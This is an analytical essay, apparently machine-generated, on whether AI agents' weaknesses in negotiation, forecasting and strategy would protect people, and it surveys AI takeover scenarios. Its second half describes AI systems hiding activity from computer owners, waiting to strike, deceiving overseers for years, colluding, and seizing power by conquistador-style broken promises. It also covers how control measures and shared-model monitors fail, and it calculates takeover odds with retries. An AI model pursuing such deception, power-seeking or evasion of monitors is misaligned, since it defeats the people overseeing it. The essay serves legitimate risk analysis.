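Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies much. The National Communication Association, a scholarly society, says police do no better than college students. Hartwig (2011) discusses one explanation in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, which is that people have false ideas about how liars behave. Poor feedback probably lets those ideas persist, since someone who believes a lie may never find out.

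Negotiators make a different kind of mistake, missing terms that both sides would prefer. Suppose a café wants its bread at 6 a.m. and the bakery also wants to deliver at 6. Each assumes the other wants 8, so they settle on 7, which is worse for both. Thompson and Hrebec (1996) reviewed 32 experiments in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* and found such agreements to be pervasive. In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie found that most negotiators begin by assuming the other side's interests are completely opposed to their own. Both sides can leave satisfied with a bad deal because nobody tells them a better one was available.

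### Less bad, cheaper or faster

These results suggest an argument against the proposed limit, or at least against its importance, because success in a contest is relative. An agent that bargains badly can still beat a person who bargains worse, and an agent no better than a person may win by being cheaper or faster.

Kahneman and Klein describe evidence that formulas often outperform people when the available cues predict the outcome only weakly. A review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, compared experts' judgments with those of formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was no clear difference in the other 65. The formulas were often wrong, but they applied weak cues consistently, whereas a person may judge the same case differently on another day.

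Language models don't automatically share that advantage. In Wang's trading simulations, the same model could earn quite different returns from one run to the next. A developer can average several runs, but this won't remove an error common to all of them. The review also didn't cover formulas used against deceptive opponents. Kahneman and Klein say that a formula needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions unlikely to change. This is close to the proposed limit on AI agents, because adversarial and unverifiable settings tend to lack these things.

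An agent's low cost matters most when there are many small contests. Suppose a professional buyer wins 60% of the surplus in a negotiation and costs $700 in working time, while an agent wins 45% and costs $10. If the surplus is $2,000, the company keeps $500 with the professional and $890 with the agent. If the surplus is $200,000 and the percentages and costs stay the same, the company keeps over $29,000 more with the professional, because the larger share far exceeds the extra cost.

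An agent that is better than people on average can still lose to a particular person, as KataGo did to an amateur. The argument from relative performance is strongest where opponents have little chance to study the agent. It also depends on individual people being the right comparison.

### Institutions that correct individual errors

An agent attacking a company or trading in a market faces many people at once, and the rules they have built up over years. If institutions make up for the weaknesses of individuals, agents that beat single experts should still lose to well-organised groups.

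The forecasting tournament supports this, since pooling and teamwork made ordinary forecasters much more accurate. The fund managers' results support it too, because the market price that most managers fail to beat pools the knowledge of thousands of other professionals. An AI trader has to beat that same price, so doing better than the average fund manager won't be enough to earn above-market returns.

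The evidence on whether teamwork helps in negotiation is mixed. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that when at least one side was a team, the two sides together made more profit and discovered more of their shared interests. But teams did no better than individuals at winning a larger share for themselves.

Institutions also need feedback to correct errors. Investors withdraw money from funds that do badly, and these funds close more often, but this won't make the industry more skilled if their results mostly reflect luck or fashion. Inside an organisation, people may stop voicing doubts once it has committed to a plan. Kahneman and Klein recommend a "premortem", in which team members imagine that the plan has failed and each write down why.

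Agents can be pooled and criticised too. Metaculus's team of bots has roughly caught up with its team of professional forecasters, so pooling alone doesn't keep humans ahead. Fixed controls, such as requiring a phone call to a known number before changing a supplier's bank details, may be a more durable advantage. They would also protect a company whose agent followed them, and the newsroom shop's agent could have done so.

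### Familiarity and trust

People have dealt with other people all their lives, and some have business relationships that go back decades. This experience should make them better than agents at reading intentions, especially those of people they know, and should help them most where promises matter.

The lie-detection results are evidence against a general talent for reading people, and friendship doesn't reliably help. In Thompson and colleagues' experiments, teams of friends judged the other side's interests less accurately than teams of non-friends and reached fewer mutually beneficial agreements. *Relationships, goal incompatibility, and communal orientation* (Thompson and DeHarpport, 1998) found that friends' ability to spot compatible interests could also drop sharply when they negotiated with each other. Wanting to be fair may lead friends to split every issue equally when both would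 gain by trading one issue for another.

People detect lies better from what they know about a speaker's situation than from how the speaker behaves. In *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), judges who were told about the speakers' incentives to lie could tell lies from truths almost perfectly. The researchers had designed an incentive that predicted lying, so knowing about it nearly gave away the answer. Real motives are rarely so clear, but a buyer who has dealt with a supplier for years can learn what it needs, what it fears and which promises it has kept.

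An agent could use the same information if someone gave it access. Cicero already calculated whether other Diplomacy players would gain by breaking a promise. But much of what an experienced buyer knows isn't in any database, and a supplier may tell a trusted customer about a coming shortage but not a new one. The person's advantage then comes from access rather than better judgment. An agent could gain some of that advantage by acting for the trusted buyer, but an agent working against both buyer and supplier would have to earn their trust or exploit their trust in someone else.

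### A ceiling set by chance

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a ceiling in forecasting, and other contests could have one too. If they do, agents should catch up with the best people without pulling far ahead, and further training should also bring those people only small gains.

A 2023 paper by Tetlock and colleagues checked political forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. This gives some reason to doubt Kahneman and Klein's view that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history depends on too many accidents. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so this is weak evidence of how much can be predicted, but it suggests that the limit differs by subject.

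Some human errors also have nothing to do with chance. If the risk of a war is 1% a year and the years are independent, the risk over a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

People tend to underestimate how quickly small annual risks add up. A forecaster who accepts a risk of 1% for each year, but gives a much lower figure for the century than that implies, could improve the forecast without learning anything more about the world.

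Even when chance limits how much skill affects each decision's outcome, a small advantage can add up over many decisions. Suppose one side has a 52% chance of winning each of a series of independent encounters, and whoever wins the most encounters wins the contest. That side wins a contest of 101 encounters about 66% of the time, and one of 1,001 about 90% of the time. This is why skilled poker players come out ahead despite the luck in each hand. The limit on skill protects the weaker side best when a contest depends on a few large decisions, which is also where an agent's speed and low cost help it least.

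## Whether an AI catastrophe requires outplaying people

If an AI had to win one decisive struggle against alert opponents to take over, a weakness in adversarial settings would protect people. Some arguments for AI catastrophe don't involve such a struggle. In some of them, people recognise their opponent too late, and in others, catastrophe results from a series of decisions that each seemed sensible at the time, without any opponent.

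### Open conflict with a workforce of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, considers the most direct conflict in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He asks whether AI systems would win if they cooperated to attack people, leaving aside why they would attack. He thinks they could win, even if they were no cleverer than people. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trained the first AI with human-level skill at remote work could then run a huge number of copies.

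Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training would then pay for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

of work, or about 300 million copies working for a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If a copy took ten times as much computation to run, there would be 30 million. Either way, Karnofsky expects the number to grow as the copies earn money, rent more hardware and learn to use it more efficiently.

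Much of this work would be research and programming, which agents already do well. It is less certain that they could make the money, because Karnofsky expects some of it to come from trading, where copies of one model would compete for the same mispricings.

In this account, people could resist either early on, before the AI systems have computers that people can't shut down, or in the final conflict. In between, the systems mostly behave well and wait, as would-be revolutionaries do until they have a real chance of success. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. The early stage looks like the weakest part of the plan, because the systems would have to hide their activity from the computers' owners. Avoiding detection is also the skill on which Irregular saw almost no progress between two recent OpenAI models.

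One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AI systems side with one another against people. But he assumes they would cooperate without arguing for it, and the evidence from earlier cases is mixed. In Andon Labs' simulated market, models from different companies agreed on prices and then undercut each other. In the contests on defended networks, one AI stopped another. Copies of the same model would probably cooperate better, since they tend to make the same choices even without communicating. They would also share weaknesses, so a trick that worked on one copy would probably work on the others.

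### Quiet accumulation of power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines AI systems that seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He relies less than some other writers on a sudden leap in capabilities or on one actor coming to dominate the world. His argument has six premises, each with a rough probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

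65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%.

The first four premises are that people will be able to build capable, planning AI systems by 2070, that they will have strong incentives to do so, that safe versions will be much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones, and that some systems will seek power in harmful ways. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until it has disempowered nearly everyone, and this is the premise for which human resistance matters most. The sixth is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

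If the proposed limit cut the fifth figure from 40% to 10%, the total would fall from about 5% to 1.3%, so some risk would remain. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, which the same cut would also reduce by three quarters.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, people notice the danger. Researchers at the leading company find evidence that their best AI system is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese rival catches up. The story then splits into two endings, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

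The committee's choice resembles what happened in the newsroom shop, where the agents spotted the forged minutes but accepted them anyway. People can lose because they are in a hurry or don't want to believe the evidence, even if nobody has outwitted them. In the branch that ends in extinction, however, the AI also has to deceive people for years, even though they can adapt and some of them have the job of checking on it. The scenario makes this plausible by assuming that the AI has become superintelligent. That assumes the proposed limit is already gone, so the scenario can't be evidence against it.

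### Handing over control without a fight

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a slower failure in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In his scenario, society uses AI to pursue what it can measure, such as reported crime or company profits, as a substitute for what people want, such as safety or useful products. As the AI systems get better at improving the measurements, the measurements become less reliable signs of how things are going, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society. The essay's second part is closer to Karnofsky's scenario. In it, AI systems that seek influence spread through society until a crisis makes many of them fail at once.

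AI's weakness at unverifiable work does not protect against the first of these failures and could make it more likely. This failure happens because AI is much better at improving a metric than at achieving what the metric was supposed to measure.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to look after people, even though each replacement made sense to whoever decided on it. Suppose a government raises 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages today and 10% in thirty years. A general strike that would force it to negotiate today would cost it little revenue by then.

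Voters, unions and courts could resist this process, but they would mostly be opposing other people who benefit from it, so an AI system wouldn't have to outplay anyone. The proposed limit would still help people keep some of their influence. If agents stayed poor at bargaining, management and politics, institutions would continue to need people for that work.

### Accidents and misuse

An accident doesn't need an opponent either. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a misbehaving AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They think the greater problem would be one company having so much control. They also mention the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with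 new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading. People can learn from an accident in this way only if it leaves them able to respond.

When someone deliberately misuses an AI, they supply the goal and any cunning the plan requires. The AI may only have to solve technical problems, some of which have solutions that can be checked quickly, so a weakness in strategy would restrict it less. The defenders are institutions such as police forces, health services and software companies, and they may be too slow.

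The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes a passage in which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend placing defences where attacks arrive, because restrictions on the model won't stop every misuse. Against fraudulent emails, for example, they favour spam filters, safer browsers and staff training over models that refuse to write emails. This approach works well for common, survivable attacks, since defenders see many examples, but it would work less well for a rare attack that did enormous damage the first time.

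| Scenario | Who could resist | Does the AI have to outplay them? |
|---|---|---|
| Open conflict | Owners of the computers, governments, armies | Yes, at the beginning and the end |
| Quiet accumulation of power | Developers, auditors, regulators | Yes, for as long as they are looking |
| Misuse | Police, health services, software companies | Partly, and a person can do the planning |
| Gradual handover | Voters, unions, courts | No, they mainly face other people |
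| Accident | Nobody | No |

### The case that strategy favours people

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They call the goals in such work short-term, because someone can judge a bridge design or a program on its own merits. A long-term goal, such as making a country richer over a generation, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has been tried. In their view, the contest that matters is between an AI with long-term goals and people helped by AIs with short-term goals. The AI with long-term goals would therefore face defenders with most of the same tools, and would need a large advantage in strategy to win.

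They doubt that such an advantage is possible, because the future quickly becomes unpredictable. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones for only a week or two, and the advantage of sophisticated planning may fade similarly when plans involve many people over many years. Long plans are also hard to learn by practice. If an agent gets a reward only at the end, and every step has a 5% risk of a dead end, about 60% of its attempts will get through ten steps, but only about 0.6% will get through a hundred.

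Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on the ability to process information, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. This is weak evidence about AI, because companies choose executives for many qualities, and a person who is exceptional at one is often ordinary at the others. An AI system might not have to make that trade-off.

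The Vending-Bench 2 results fit Barak and Edelman's argument better, since even the best model earned far less than a strong human strategy might. But scores have risen quickly, and an attacker may not need a brilliant strategy. Barak and Edelman count hacking and technological research as short-term skills, and a large workforce with those skills could follow a fairly ordinary plan and change it as events unfolded, without predicting anything years ahead. One reader of their essay also objected that an AI would need to find only one strategy that worked, whereas the argument is about strategies in general.

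The arrangement they describe, in which AI advises people, may not last either. As they mention in a footnote, a person and a chess program together used to beat programs playing alone, but once programs improved, the person apparently had nothing to add. If the same happened in business or war, organisations that let AI make the decisions would gain an advantage over those that didn't, and people would hand over control voluntarily.

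### Withholding power from capable systems

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. In their view, a highly capable system is dangerous only if it also gains power, so they would put most of the effort into preventing that. They suggest audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, actions that people can reverse, and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. None of these requires a person to be cleverer than the AI or to approve its every action. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their restatement from September 2025, adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. The ceilings they predict for AI's forecasting and persuasion would also make control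 easier.

They expect businesses to want such controls, because unreliable AI is bad for business. Cruise, a driverless-car company, expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Where market forces aren't enough, they expect regulators to step in, as happened with food safety and aviation. But they exclude military AI from the analysis, saying it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. This is a serious gap here, because competition could weaken caution most in armed forces, where an AI system with too much access could also do the most harm.

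The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied that the boldest users of AI will matter more than the careful ones. It was thinking of AI companies, governments and armed forces, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slow adoption came largely from hospitals and courts.

The AI Futures Project also argued that ordinary computer security assumes that defenders know which of their own systems they can trust, that attackers spend less than a hostile state would, and that the law will still be in force after the attack. A sufficiently capable AI opponent could violate all three assumptions. The group compared this situation to that of intelligence agencies, which need good computer security but also have to worry about whether their own staff are spies.

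The comparison is also a problem for Barak and Edelman, because people who rely on AI for defence have to trust it. The shop's chief executive, Seymour Cash, was a poor check on Claudius partly because both ran on the same model. If most companies bought their monitoring from two or three developers, a single flaw could disable many defences that looked independent. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. This would reduce the danger if the simpler systems could follow what the more capable ones were doing.

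The two sides disagree less about the near future. The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI remains near human level, and that it could give people time to find something better. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts to improve itself repeatedly. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long such controls would work. A later reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that the effects of AI may not stay gradual even if they start that way.

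### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In a few cases, small groups have defeated much larger societies. Kokotajlo discusses three in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had conquered the Aztec capital by 1521. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

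Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors' technology was better but not overwhelmingly so, and that the rest of their success came from skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. They exploited local conflicts, broke promises when they could get away with it, and won allies. He concludes that an AI might take over without vastly superior technology or unlimited powers of persuasion.

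A commenter on the essay, citing Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, argued instead that European diseases did most of the damage. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived, and it struck the Aztecs before Cortés's final assault. Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to those diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed. Disease can't explain Afonso's success, but his case is the least like a takeover because he took ports rather than whole empires.

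Historians also object to the idea that a handful of Europeans did the conquering. Matthew Restall argued in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that native allies did most of the fighting, and that large areas stayed independent long after the Spaniards had declared victory. Kokotajlo's own figures give Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 allies in the final assault. Many of the written accounts also come from the conquerors, who had reason to exaggerate their own cleverness. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, a paper in a student history journal, that the conquerors presented the campaign as a just war.

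These disagreements affect what the precedents imply for AI. If the conquerors won through diplomacy and deception, they relied on the very skills that agents would lack under the proposed limit. If they won mainly because of disease and local rebellions, an AI might need less cunning but would need a society already in crisis. An AI that advised one human faction in a war could benefit from a crisis similarly. Kokotajlo suggests that such a faction might win and then find that its advisers had become the real rulers.

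The defenders did adapt. The people of the Aztec capital drove Cortés out in 1520, inflicting heavy losses, and the Inca ruler Manco Inca later wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But Pizarro could repeat Cortés's tactic of taking the emperor hostage because the Inca court had apparently never heard of it. Modern governments would hear of such an attack within hours, although they might not agree on how to respond.

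### Ten steps or twenty attempts

People who doubt that AI could take over often count the steps in the plan, while people who worry about it often count the attempts. Suppose a takeover needs ten steps and an AI has a 90% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent and any failure ends the plan, the chance of success is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

Now suppose that each attempt has only a 5% chance of success, but there are twenty independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

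1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If each step of a ten-step plan has a 74% chance of success, the whole plan has a 5% chance. So a mediocre planner with twenty attempts is more likely to succeed than a good planner with one.

Both results depend heavily on the steps being independent. Suppose the defenders are equally likely to be inattentive, in which case every step succeeds, or alert, in which case each step has an 80% chance of success. Each step still has a 90% chance on average, but the whole plan now succeeds about 55% of the time, because an AI that gets past the first few steps is probably facing inattentive defenders. Retries help the AI even more. If it can retry each failed step once without anyone noticing, each step has a 99% chance of success and the whole plan has a 90% chance.

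The chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds depends on whether defenders can learn from earlier attempts or stop the attacker. In every row below, the attacker makes up to twenty attempts, and the first has a 5% chance of success.

| What happens after a failed attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 64% |
| Defenders cut the next attempt's chance by a tenth | 36% |
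| There is a one-in-five chance that defenders stop the attacker for good | 21% |
| Defenders halve the next attempt's chance | 10% |
| The attacker learns, and the next attempt's chance rises by a tenth | 96% |

If defenders halve the chance of success after each attempt, the total chance stays near 10% however many attempts there are. But defenders can learn only from failures that they notice and understand, while an attacker may learn from all of them. Pelrine's wins against a bot that never changed are an extreme case of one-sided learning. On the other hand, a single AI system that people catch and shut down doesn't get twenty attempts.

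The attempts may also come from different attackers. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* points out that even if the first highly capable AI is safe, every later one must be safe too, or the existing ones must be able to stop it. Stopping one attacker for good, as in the third row, would leave the others free to try. Defenders would still learn something from their failures, provided that companies and governments reported them to one another.

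### Time for defenders to learn

How much defenders learn between attempts depends partly on how fast AI develops. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that Kokotajlo and a colleague, Thomas Larsen, want superintelligence to arrive over perhaps a decade or more, rather than a single year, so that society has longer to prepare. In their group's new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway self-improvement and then spend a decade solving alignment. The same month, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list.

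Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about the speed of development because they think that benefits and risks arise when people use AI, and that institutions can intervene at that stage. *AI is not normal technology* argues that slowing down could be dangerous because adversaries may speed up their attacks while defenders hold back. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper by Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, combines the two concerns. It argues that people must keep meaningful influence over a world shared with AI, and that rival powers need enough stability among themselves to make this possible.

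A slowdown would give defenders more time to learn from each failure if every developer joined it, but if only the careful ones did, defenders could have weaker tools against the same number of attacks.
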